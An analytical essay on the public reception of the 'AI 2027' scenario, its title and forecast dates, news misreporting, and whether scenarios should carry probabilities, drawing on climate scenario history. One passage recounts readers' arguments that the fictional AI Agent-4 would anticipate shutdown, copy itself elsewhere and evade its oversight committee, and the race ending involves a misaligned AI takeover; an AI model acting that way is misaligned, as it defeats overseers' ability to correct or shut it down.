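Until somebody runs that test, we can only judge how people read a branching AI scenario from the public reception of *AI 2027*. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, and 166,000 watched one podcast interview. Lifland told AXRP that the attention was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

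The evidence consists of comments, reviews and news stories. Commenters are people who cared enough to write, and many of them move in the same circles as the authors. News stories show what journalists chose to repeat, but not what they or their audiences believe. None of these sources records what people expected before they read the scenario, so they can't show how much it changed their expectations.

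### A caveat in a footnote

The introduction to *AI 2027* calls the scenario "our best guess". In a footnote to that sentence, the AI Futures Project describes the story as "something like our mode" and the authors' median date for AGI as "somewhat longer", but gives no years and refers readers to a separate forecast. According to its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so "somewhat longer" meant one year after 2027 for Kokotajlo and four for Lifland. Scott Alexander was more open about the problem in his Astral Codex Ten launch post, which he subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

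Some readers understood the caveat at once. In an April 2025 review that MIRI published, which gives his own opinion and not the institute's, Max Harms explained that, as far as he knew, nobody connected with the project expected events to move as fast as the story. He also predicted the backlash, writing that people would look back and call the scenario too fast because some individually unlikely event would have slowed things down. He wished AI 2027 had made this prediction itself, and more visibly.

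Other attentive readers also made mistakes. One, who had played the tabletop exercise and commented on the website before publication, described the story as "a baseline or median scenario" when writing about a podcast interview with Kokotajlo and colleagues. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* wrongly reports that Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication. He had announced the change in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out. Both writers knew the project well, so carelessness can't fully explain their mistakes.

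The date also dominated the early arguments. Kokotajlo and colleagues invited sceptics to bet against them, and complained that most of the offers were about whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would happen in 2027 or 2028. One sceptic bet $100 that AI would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Bets probably exaggerate the interest in dates, since a bet needs a deadline and nobody could collect on one about human extinction. But published criticism often focused on timing too. Of the six critics Kokotajlo and colleagues answered in their first round-up, four argued mainly about how fast AI would progress, citing tariffs, commercial pressures, research bottlenecks and flaws in the forecasting model.

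### The dispute of November 2025

In November 2025, Kokotajlo agreed in a post on X that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. He added that the authors' timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published and had since lengthened a bit. His usual estimate was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

On 22 November, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a paragraph to the website's introduction "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they don't know exactly when AGI will be built, that 2027 was their most likely year at the time of publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. Most of this had been in the footnote since April. The new paragraph also links to their latest forecasts, but it still gives no year for the old medians.

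Critics in online discussions objected to the title more than to the missing numbers. One thought the title sacrificed credibility in 2027 to get attention in 2025. Others worried that if 2027 passed uneventfully, people would use the failed date to dismiss later, better-supported warnings. Some asked whether the authors had believed in the date or had picked it to frighten people.

One of the authors replied that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. He said the team finished the draft in December 2024 and spent the following months editing it. He also pointed to the footnote and to interviews in which he had given his later date. The project's record of past forecasts supports this account, because it shows Kokotajlo's median at 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025. The authors did not invent an early date for effect, but their lead author's median had already moved past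 2027 when they published AI 2027.

### The headlines of January 2026

The AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model in December 2025, and in January several news outlets reported that the project had postponed the end of humanity. The project then listed what it considered the mistakes in this coverage.

| Mistake, according to the AI Futures Project | Outlets |
|---|---|
| Implied that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027 | *Guardian*, *Inc.*, *Daily Mirror* |
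| Compared the old mode with the new model's output at median settings | *Guardian*, *Independent*, *Washington Post*, *Daily Mirror* |
| Compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median | *Washington Post* |
| Presented a forecast that used Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view | *Guardian*, *Independent*, *Washington Post*, *Daily Mirror* |

The second and third mistakes make the authors' change of mind look larger than it was. A reader who compares the 2027 in the title with the new model's date for superintelligence, 2034, will think the forecast slipped by seven years in nine months. Each author's own median for AGI moved less. Kokotajlo's went from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. If a bare year means the middle of that year, as the project assumes, these are delays of about two and a half and three and a half years. Both shifts are still large for nine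 months, and both go in the direction critics had predicted.

The new paragraph did not prevent these stories, which appeared about six weeks after it was added to the website. *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the *Guardian* story as carried by the *Irish Examiner*, quotes Kokotajlo's statement that the authors' timelines were longer than 2027 when they published. Yet two paragraphs earlier, it says that they now expect AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". The reporter had evidently seen the caveat, but a story about a change of mind needs an old date and a new one, and the 2027 in the title was easier to use than "somewhat longer".

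### Careless readers or a misleading title

Defenders of AI 2027 can say that readers ignored a caveat in the first footnote, a joke in the subtitle of the launch post, and several interviews. The mix-up over Lifland's settings supports this defense. The website stated beside its graphs that the default forecast used his settings, but four outlets still attributed the forecast to Kokotajlo. The project has since changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings because it expects people to keep making the mistake.

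On the other hand, the title is the one part of the document that everybody sees, and it contains a year without a qualification. The introduction says the authors aim for "predictive accuracy", so it is natural to read that year as the prediction. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that his 2021 story was not a prediction in the sense of being confident about everything in it, and that *AI 2027* used a very similar method. That distinction is reasonable, but readers can't learn it from the title.

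The AI 2027 team accepts part of the blame, conceding that it did not report its new mode or its old medians "very prominently". Lifland told AXRP that the name contributed more than the team had anticipated to people's focus on dates. He thought the effect was partly good, since many readers came to believe that advanced AI could arrive soon, which was roughly what the team intended. But some fixated on 2027 exactly, or were annoyed to learn that it was not the team's median.

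Before publication, the team surveyed its members on the title. Kokotajlo ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. He later wrote that only his third choice would have been better than the title they used. But the web address proposed for the third title also contained the year 2027, and a critic of the title they used pointed out that only a few paragraphs of the scenario describe what superintelligence looks like.

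Both explanations are partly right, but the title explains more, because it accounts for mistakes by people who had read the document closely. A plainer title might still not have conveyed a spread of dates. One commenter suspected that most people treat a 10 percent chance of disaster as either no chance or a certainty. If so, people will repeat any single prominent year as a forecast.

The second ending, which the authors had added partly to avoid looking overconfident, couldn't correct this because it keeps almost the same date.

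### Readers who did not believe in the slowdown

Some readers found both endings realistic, but Harms accepted only the race ending. He thought the slowdown ending contained "wildly optimistic miracles" and called it "an exercise in hope". He did not object to such exercises and had written one himself, but he wanted authors to label them clearly.

He gave several reasons for his doubts:

- Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*, would know that the committee might shut it down, and would copy itself elsewhere as a precaution.
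- Political leaders who are used to managing people would ask for better oversight, not for a fundamentally different kind of mind.
- If one country paused, the other would overtake it, and if both paused, enthusiasts would restart the work somewhere else.
- An American election in the middle of all this would be much less calm than the one in the story.

Another reader, Wei Dai, raised a point close to the first of these, asking why Agent-4 lets OpenBrain lock the memory its copies share when Agent-4 knows the techniques that could expose it and may be able to read the company's network traffic. Kokotajlo called this a good objection but replied that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research and weaker at corporate politics, that the committee might act before Agent-4 heard about the decision, and that escaping earlier would have been very risky. He also suggested that anyone who expects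 Agent-4 to talk its way out of trouble could treat the point as an objection to the slowdown ending, since Agent-4 does roughly that in the race ending.

The second ending did not widen the range of outcomes that a reader like Harms considered realistic. He examined the slowdown ending in detail and rejected it, so he had not anchored on the race ending by accident. The authors agreed that the race ending was more likely. Their published reply lists eight of his criticisms and responds briefly to three, but does not mention his claim that only one ending is realistic.

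The race ending of AI 2027, which readers usually remember as the one where everybody dies, makes extinction look more certain than its authors thought it was. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill all humans below 50 percent, and that many of the authors were close to 50 percent when they wrote the story. He said it would take such an AI very little to keep people alive, and it might care about them slightly. The authors therefore thought a takeover that leaves humans alive was about as likely as one that kills them, but they did not write that ending. A reader who concludes from the story that losing control of AI means extinction is more confident of that than the authors were.

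### Requests for another ending

One commenter, whose organisation had worked on the website, said soon after publication that they would have liked a third scenario. With only two, AI 2027 came across to them as a rhetorical device, warning people that they would end up in the race ending unless they changed their behaviour, though they accepted that this was not the intention. They thought a third story, about a different kind of concern, would have encouraged readers to work out for themselves how events might unfold instead of picking a side and arguing for it.

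This resembles Wack's preference for different worlds over different outcomes in one world. It also fits the experiments in which people became less biased after explaining any plausible alternative, not only the opposite one. Nobody knows whether a third story would have worked on these readers, but it would at least have made it harder to treat the endings as a reward and a punishment.

A blogger named Yitzi soon published a third story, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests slow the growth of computing power and delay the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that this could happen, and that such shocks were one reason their median was later than their mode. Lifland reasoned the same way about startling events. If each of the three shocks had a 30 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would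 be about 66 percent. The reply explains the later dates better than the footnote did, but it appeared in a blog post that far fewer people will have read than the scenario.

Another reader asked for a good ending that the authors would recommend, because the slowdown ending comes with a warning that they don't endorse many of the actions in it. Others agreed, and one feared that readers without a believable route to success would become fatalistic. Harms mentioned a related worry, that a story about an unavoidable race could help bring one about, but he thought forecasters should tell the truth as they see it.

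An author answered that the team had tried to write such an ending but found it hard to make it feel realistic. In their abandoned outline, the leading American and Chinese projects both stop after clear evidence of misalignment. The two governments sign a treaty to pause, enforced by controls on computing power. Researchers then take one to 20 years, or longer, to solve alignment, and a large share of humanity gets a vote on what the resulting AI should do.

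The reader who had asked replied that big policy changes tend to sound unrealistic in advance, even when they later happen. People would have laughed at a prediction that a Soviet leader would simply let the republics leave. If so, a method that keeps only the steps its authors find believable will tend to leave out sudden political reversals, and readers will underrate them. The group eventually published a recommended path in *AI 2040*, but in its first year *AI 2027* offered readers only a disaster and a success that its own authors would not recommend.

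Lifland had hoped that readers would fill more of these gaps. He told AXRP that people did submit alternative scenarios, but they were less exciting than the team had wanted. He was disappointed by how little high-quality work built on the story, given how many people had read it.

### What news stories and videos repeated

Journalists who retold *AI 2027* in a sentence or two usually gave it one ending. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo at length for the *New York Times* in May, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. The transcript's headline was "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", and the line below it suggested that losing your job might be the best case. People lose their jobs in both endings, but in the better one they also become rich, stay in control of AI and start to settle the solar system.

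The news stories of January 2026 led with destruction. *Inc.*'s *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opens by stating that Kokotajlo predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 at the earliest, and humanity dies only in the race ending, in mid-2030. The article's opening merges these two events and places both in April 2027, when the scenario's AI race is still under way.

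TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) opens with a similar summary, in which "uncontrolled" development of AI leads to the destruction of humanity. *Inc.* uses the word "unchecked". Neither summary otherwise refers to the branch point. The adjectives imply that controlled development might turn out differently, but a reader can't tell from them that *AI 2027* includes an ending in which it does.

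The Irish Examiner's version is the most accurate of these. It says that the AI kills all humans "in one possible ending", so readers know there are others. But it also remarks that the new forecast has no date for the destruction of humanity, as though the authors had withdrawn an earlier forecast. The original date was there because the plot needed one. Lifland told AXRP that the authors did not feel strongly about how long the AI would wait and had not thought much about the exact timing. They cared about the point of no return, which they put at the end of 2027.

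Only some of the coverage focused on extinction. Harms began his April 2025 review by complaining that others were burying the most important part, that the authors believed there was a strong chance everyone would be dead within six years. The early critics he may have had in mind wrote about computing power and China. Nine months later, headlines led with the deaths and left out the doubts. Neither kind of coverage gave the slowdown ending much space.

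One YouTube host went through *AI 2027* page by page without giving his opinion and received 575 comments. The channel AI Explained summarised the scenario, then argued that it underrated China's chances, the public's likely anger about AI that can hack, and the gap between test scores and useful work. The host of another channel, Doom Debates, thought the scenario did not go far enough. A critic of the forecasts later complained that a video about the scenario had drawn millions of views. View counts show that many people learned about *AI 2027* without visiting its website, but they do not show which ending viewers remembered.

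On the AI 2027 website, readers choose an ending and can go back for the other. A video doesn't offer that choice, so its maker has to decide whether to include both endings and which to put last. Once other people retold the story, its authors no longer controlled how the endings appeared.

### Readers in government

*AI 2027* also reached politicians. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) calls it "the bleak forecast at the center of this year's doom discourse", and jokes that seemingly everyone had read it or at least seen a tweet about it, "even JD Vance!" The remark suggests that the American vice president had heard of the scenario, but doesn't show whether he read one ending, both or a summary.

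The endings give an official different things to worry about. The race ending is a warning against trusting a misaligned AI just because a rival is close behind. An official who knows only that story could reasonably conclude that the government should step in and slow the leading company down. In the slowdown ending, the government steps in, but it concentrates so much power that the authors consider an end to democracy plausible.

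## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Government officials have read climate scenarios for more than two decades, but AI scenarios for only a few years. Like the AI sets described earlier, the climate scenarios usually came without probabilities.

### How a high-emissions pathway became "business as usual"

Climate modellers can't project warming without assuming how much greenhouse gas people will emit, which depends on choices nobody has made yet. So they agree on a few emissions scenarios and run their models on each. In the early 2010s they adopted four, called the Representative Concentration Pathways, or RCPs. The number in each name is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. RCP8.5 was the highest, and its developers introduced it in 2011 as a scenario of "comparatively high" emissions. None of the four was assigned a probability.

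The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) notes that scientific and popular writers nevertheless widely described RCP8.5 as "business as usual". They did so partly because the other three pathways came from model runs that assumed some climate policy, so a researcher who wanted to show the effects of doing nothing had only RCP8.5 to use. "Business as usual" can mean a world without new policies, but many people take it to mean the future they should expect.

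In January 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers to stop presenting RCP8.5, the worst-case scenario, as the most likely one in their *Nature* article *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. RCP8.5 requires the world to burn about five times as much coal by the end of the century, which they considered very unlikely given cheaper clean energy and existing policies. They expected about 3°C of warming under current policies.

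Other climate scientists responded quickly. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, replied on the day the comment appeared and contrasted its 3°C with the 3 to 5°C usually cited from earlier assessments. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but thought the change "just not very substantive". The label does matter to people outside the field, though, because calling a high-end pathway "business as usual" makes a study of coastal flooding risk seem to describe what will happen.

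Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) gave the most direct defence of RCP8.5, calling it "neither problematic nor misleading" in the full title of *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*. They had earlier shown that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within about 1 percent of the pathway's. Hausfather and Peters replied that two moderate next-generation pathways fitted near-term emissions much better than RCP8.5's successor did. Neither comparison settles whether RCP8.5 is likely in 2100, because most of its extra coal use comes after the periods compared.

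### What the newest climate scenarios do

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario set that climate modellers are starting to run. Van Vuuren and colleagues call the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor of RCP8.5, "implausible", citing the cost of renewables, new climate policies and recent emissions. The new set has seven scenarios with plain names and no longer includes a world without climate policy.

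Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, estimated the warming in each by running it through 841 versions of a simple climate model.

| Scenario | Emissions | Warming in 2100 (5–95 percent range) |
|---|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, with policies rolled back | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | Like High until mid-century, then a rapid fall | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Current policies frozen | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
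| Medium-to-Low | Like Medium until 2040, then a gradual fall | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely to stay below 2°C | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | A later fall, then net removal of greenhouse gases | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | As low as plausible | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

High and High-to-Low form a branching scenario with a branch point around mid-century, and Medium and Medium-to-Low form another that branches in 2040.

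The ranges in the table are conditional probabilities. They show how uncertain the climate's response would be if people emitted a given amount, but not how likely people are to emit that amount. This approach makes sense because physicists can test a climate model against the past, but nobody has a comparable model of what voters and governments will decide.

Van Vuuren and colleagues say they give no odds for the scenarios themselves because published probabilistic projections of emissions depend on methods and subjective judgements that the field does not widely share. They do make some judgements of likelihood. They define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood" of occurring, expect most people to find the extremes less likely than the middle, and warn that Medium is not a "most likely" scenario. They also acknowledge that the real future could fall outside the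 range. Readers therefore get a rough ranking but can't tell whether High has a 1 percent or a 15 percent chance.

Retiring the old pathway also caused confusion. On 17 May 2026, President Trump posted "GOOD RIDDANCE", according to Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) quote more of the post in *On the death of RCP8.5*, including Trump's claim that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. He was treating a high-end scenario as a failed forecast. In *The Retreat Continues* (2026), Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of these scenarios, also presented the lower numbers as a withdrawal.

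RCP8.5, the old top scenario, projects about 1.7°C more warming in 2100 than today's current-policy path. Hausfather estimates that progress in cutting emissions probably explains about 0.7°C of that difference. The other 1°C was there from the start, because RCP8.5 never represented a likely outcome. Someone who had taken it as a forecast would attribute the whole 1.7°C either to the success of climate policy or to an error by scientists.

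### The dispute over giving odds

Climate scientists had argued about this long before RCP8.5. In 2000, a team working for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 emissions scenarios and declined to say which were more likely. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, criticised that decision in *Nature* the following year, arguing that governments can't decide how much to do about dangerous warming without some idea of how likely it is. He thought readers would supply their own odds if the experts gave none, and he trusted the scenario team's subjective estimates more than those of interest groups that could pick whichever scenario suited them.

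Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that Schneider was applying an idea of probability from the natural sciences. Scientists can repeat an experiment and count the results, but emissions depend on social choices that happen once and influence one another. Grübler and Nakicenovic also feared that "expert" odds would be spurious and would hide how much is unknown. Their first objection resembles Shackle's. Their second is about how readers treat numbers, since a figure such as 12 percent looks equally reliable whether it comes from a thousand observations or a guess.

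In 2008, Granger Morgan and David Keith returned to the question, drawing on psychological research. They argued that detailed storylines breed overconfidence, because each added detail makes a story seem more likely and makes other routes to the same emissions harder to imagine. They favoured explicit probability judgements about the quantities that matter. On this view, a story's details affect the reader's estimate even when no probability is given, so omitting one doesn't make the story neutral.

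The later history of RCP8.5 supports Schneider's prediction. Readers did supply their own odds, and these were poor, with many readers treating an unlikely pathway as the expected one. But the case is a weak test of the effect of omitting probabilities, because the label "business as usual" is close to a statement of likelihood. Readers might have been less likely to misread a set with neutral names and no odds, and nobody yet knows how they will treat the seven new scenarios. The case also doesn't show that odds assigned in 2011 would have been accurate.

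Grübler and Nakicenovic's point about social choices matters most when the reader makes the choice. A minister deciding whether to slow down AI gains little from being told that a slowdown has a 30 percent chance, because that estimate is partly a prediction of the minister's own decision. The minister needs to know how likely a good outcome is with a slowdown and without one. Climate scientists publish conditional figures of this kind for warming, but *AI 2027* gives none for its two endings.

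Scenario planners also object that people who learn that a future has a 5 percent chance will stop thinking about it. The objection is familiar from Shell, where managers treated each story in turn as certain. Some readers probably would stop, but leaving out the number doesn't guarantee that they will think about every story. The British health department dropped both scenarios of slowing progress from a set that had no probabilities. An official who has a probability can at least weigh it against the size of the possible loss, and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe would justify a good deal of preparation.

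### Asking experts about slow, moderate and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same group of people about AI in repeated waves. LEAP (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) and 1,022 members of the public responded to a wave in August and September 2025. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

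One of the panel's questions uses three short scenarios for 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, completes years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer without help. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of progress, not how likely each scenario was. The institute's early summary had nonetheless said that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario.

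Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a corrected version, in which the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose rapid progress and 28 percent to choose slow progress. That leaves 49 percent for moderate progress.

An expected share of votes can differ greatly from a probability. Suppose an invented expert thinks that the panel is equally likely to vote in one of two ways:

| | Rapid | Moderate | Slow |
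|---|---|---|---|
| AI does well by 2030 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| AI disappoints | 6% | 48% | 46% |
| Average | 23% | 49% | 28% |

This expert's answers match the published averages exactly. Yet the expert sees no chance that the panel will favour the rapid scenario, because moderate progress wins the most votes in both cases. Another expert could give the same answers while believing there is a 23 percent chance that the whole panel will choose the rapid scenario.

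The wording has the advantage of giving the question a definite answer, since the institute can count votes but nobody can directly measure whether the world of 2030 "is" a scenario. However, the institute shouldn't report the forecast of the vote count as the probability of the scenario.

The same critic thought that even the slow scenario assumed very fast progress, and that respondents had no option for anything slower. A member of the project replied that "best matching" covers futures slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one, and that the question was not meant to explore extremes. On that reading, the three answers cover every outcome, but each becomes less specific. A vote for slow progress could come from someone who expects exactly the world described or from someone who expects AI to barely advance after 2025. Offering three options may also push answers towards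 a third each.

A single average forecast shows neither how uncertain each expert is nor how much the experts disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts.

In a later wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked when the rapid scenario would arrive. A question about dates lets panellists spread their probability over many years instead of sorting one year into three categories. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) also reports forecasts for artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined very strictly. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster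 in 2047.

Surveys can also assign probabilities to what follows a branch point. In a pilot for METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times faster if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Their answers don't depend on how likely they thought that condition was. With only 18 people, the results matter less than the method, which could be applied to the committee's vote in *AI 2027*.

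### The distributions behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project publishes probability distributions for the dates of several milestones and revises them as evidence arrives. One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. By April, these revisions had partly reversed the delays that newspapers reported in January.

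*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which the project released in August, combines three estimates of this date, extrapolated from trends in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the revenue of the leading AI company, and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The project trusts uplift most because the level that corresponds to an Automated Coder is clearer for uplift than for the other two measures.

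Its simplest version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19:

months needed = 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21

That gives a date in spring 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the project derives from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the wait is only 15 months. The result therefore depends heavily on employees' guesses about their own productivity, which the project suspects are too high.

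The authors adjust the model's output using their own judgment. With the settings for Brendan Halstead, a co-author, the model gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. His figures leave a 20 percent chance that it will take more than eight years, which a story with a single date could not show.

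The August update also changed what the forecasts mean. The project had not been clear about whether they allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of the authors had assumed that they did not. All of the forecasts now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. They therefore exclude any future in which political intervention delays the Automated Coder, including a world that adopts Plan A, which the group recommends but does not expect to happen. A journalist who reports one of these medians as the date the authors expect omits this important assumption.

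These distributions describe the authors' uncertainty about dates, which the two endings don't show, but none of them estimates how likely the race ending is relative to the slowdown ending.

### Turning sentences from a story into questions

Metaculus hosts a series of forecasting questions based on *AI 2027*, covering AI capabilities, the race between the United States and China, and government oversight. A reader who doubts the scenario can use the forecasts to find the first milestone that other forecasters also doubt.

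Writing such questions shows how vague even a concrete scenario is. The organiser of a prediction market on the story's claims had to decide that "late 2026" means the end of the year. The organiser also had to define OpenBrain's 2026 revenue as the total from January to December, not December's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, the two figures can differ by a factor of two or more. The organiser replaced the claim that AI can do everything taught in a computer science degree with the claim that experts agree AI can fully replace a junior software engineer, which is arguably a different claim.

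As with the Foresight Institute's pathways, the odds of separate milestones don't give the odds of the whole scenario. Metaculus would need conditional questions, such as how likely an oversight committee is if AI has automated coding, to show how the odds of one step depend on another.

### Grading the part that has happened

A claim with a date can be checked even without a probability. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each measurable prediction, the project estimated a pace, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, it estimated that events were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

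Individual predictions varied considerably in accuracy. In the story, AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The project judged most of its claims without numbers to be on track, though it admitted that some were already true when it published them. It had expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals but found a lead of at most two months.

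The headline figure depends on choices the authors made after seeing the data. The mean of all 15 predictions is 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. The authors averaged by category instead, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which they considered less informative. For the length of coding tasks, the pace was 1.04 against a typical path from their 2025 model but 0.66 against the path on the graph they had shared, which contained an error. These choices don't all favour the authors, and the AI Futures Project thinks its measure of uplift may even be too harsh, since the authors later lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the story.

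By August, the project had revised the pace to 70 to 90 percent, and it used 75 percent for its own forecasts. Part of the change comes from a different list of predictions, because the project removed old ones, including the mid-2025 test scores that AI had missed. It also recorded clear failures. China had not, as far as anyone could tell, merged its AI projects under state direction, and a survey showed no growth in public concern about AI, which the project called its biggest error.

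A pace can be converted into new dates by dividing the number of months between the story's publication in April 2025 and each original date by that pace. For example, the start of 2027 is 21 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65, those 21 months become about 32 (21 / 0.65), which moves the date to December 2027.

| Event in the story | Date in the story | At 65 percent of the pace | At 75 percent |
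|---|---|---|---|
| AI starts to take over coding | Start of 2027 | December 2027 | August 2027 |
| Committee votes | October 2027 | February 2029 | August 2028 |
| Superintelligence, race ending | December 2027 | May 2029 | Late 2028 |

These dates assume a constant pace. In February, the authors expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so they placed the period between full coding automation and superintelligence later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

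All the predictions graded so far come from the part of AI 2027 that both endings share. Progress at 65 or 75 percent of the predicted pace would look the same whether the race or the slowdown ending came true, and even at the faster pace, the vote that separates them is almost two years away. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also noted that test scores get strict grades, while nobody can yet measure the story's claims about alignment. As with RCP8.5, a good match in the early years is little evidence that a scenario's ending is right.

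A pace also doesn't show whether the authors' confidence was justified. *AI 2027* gives one value for each measure and no probability, so a grader can measure each error but can't tell whether an error of that size should have been surprising. A survey of many forecasters can at least show who else was wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey from the start of 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, the survey's respondents also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a score of 88 percent by the end of the year when the actual score was 81 percent. They underestimated the revenues of leading AI companies by about half.

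### Scoring two endings

Forecasters often use the Brier score to grade probabilities. They subtract the stated probability of each possible outcome from 1 if the outcome occurred or from 0 if it did not, then square the differences and add them up. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is the worst.

Suppose, as an invented example, that *AI 2027* had given the race ending a 70 percent chance and the slowdown ending 30 percent, assuming that one of them happens. If the race ending came true, the forecast's score would be (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If the slowdown ending came true, it would be 0.98. The last column below shows each forecast's average score if the true chance of the race ending were 70 percent.

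| Odds, race/slowdown | Score after a race | Score after a slowdown | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70/30 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 90/10 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.50 |
| 100/0 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.60 |

Forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, average score by stating the probabilities they believe. A pair of endings without probabilities can't be included in the table. A grader could assign 50% to each ending, but that forecast scores 0.50 whatever happens, so the score wouldn't measure the writers' judgement.

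A single event is a poor test of a forecaster's judgement, even when the forecast includes odds. If the race ending has a 70% chance of coming true, a forecaster who exaggerates and says 90% will still outscore an honest one seven times in ten. The exaggerator reliably scores worse only over many forecasts. There will be at most one race to superintelligence, so the odds on two endings are mainly a record of what the authors believe. Testing the authors' judgement requires dozens of smaller questions.

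The two endings also need a third category, for futures that reach neither. If the authors in the invented example give only a 10 percent chance of reaching the vote roughly as they describe, their full forecast is 7 percent for the race ending, 3 percent for the slowdown ending and 90 percent for neither. If neither happens, this forecast scores about 0.02, while a reader who treats "70/30" as a forecast of the whole future scores 1.58. Odds on endings are therefore misleading unless the authors also publish the odds of the shared opening.

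### With numbers or without

The best evidence for leaving out probabilities comes from groups that work through a set of scenarios together. In the transport workshops, which had no control group, experts chose more flexible investments after using scenarios without probabilities. Leaving them out also suits scenarios that differ mainly in what the reader decides. It works badly when scenarios reach people outside the group, as happened with RCP8.5, because those readers still judge what is likely from whatever label or title they find.

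Giving each scenario a probability shows readers how likely the writers think it is. In *AI 2027*, probabilities would have shown that the writers did not consider the endings equally likely. Probabilities also let others disagree precisely. But each probability must apply to a stated class of futures rather than to one detailed story, and the list needs a "none of these" option. Even then, people may misreport the probabilities, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its panel's answers, and the way the writers divide the future into classes would still affect the probabilities people give.

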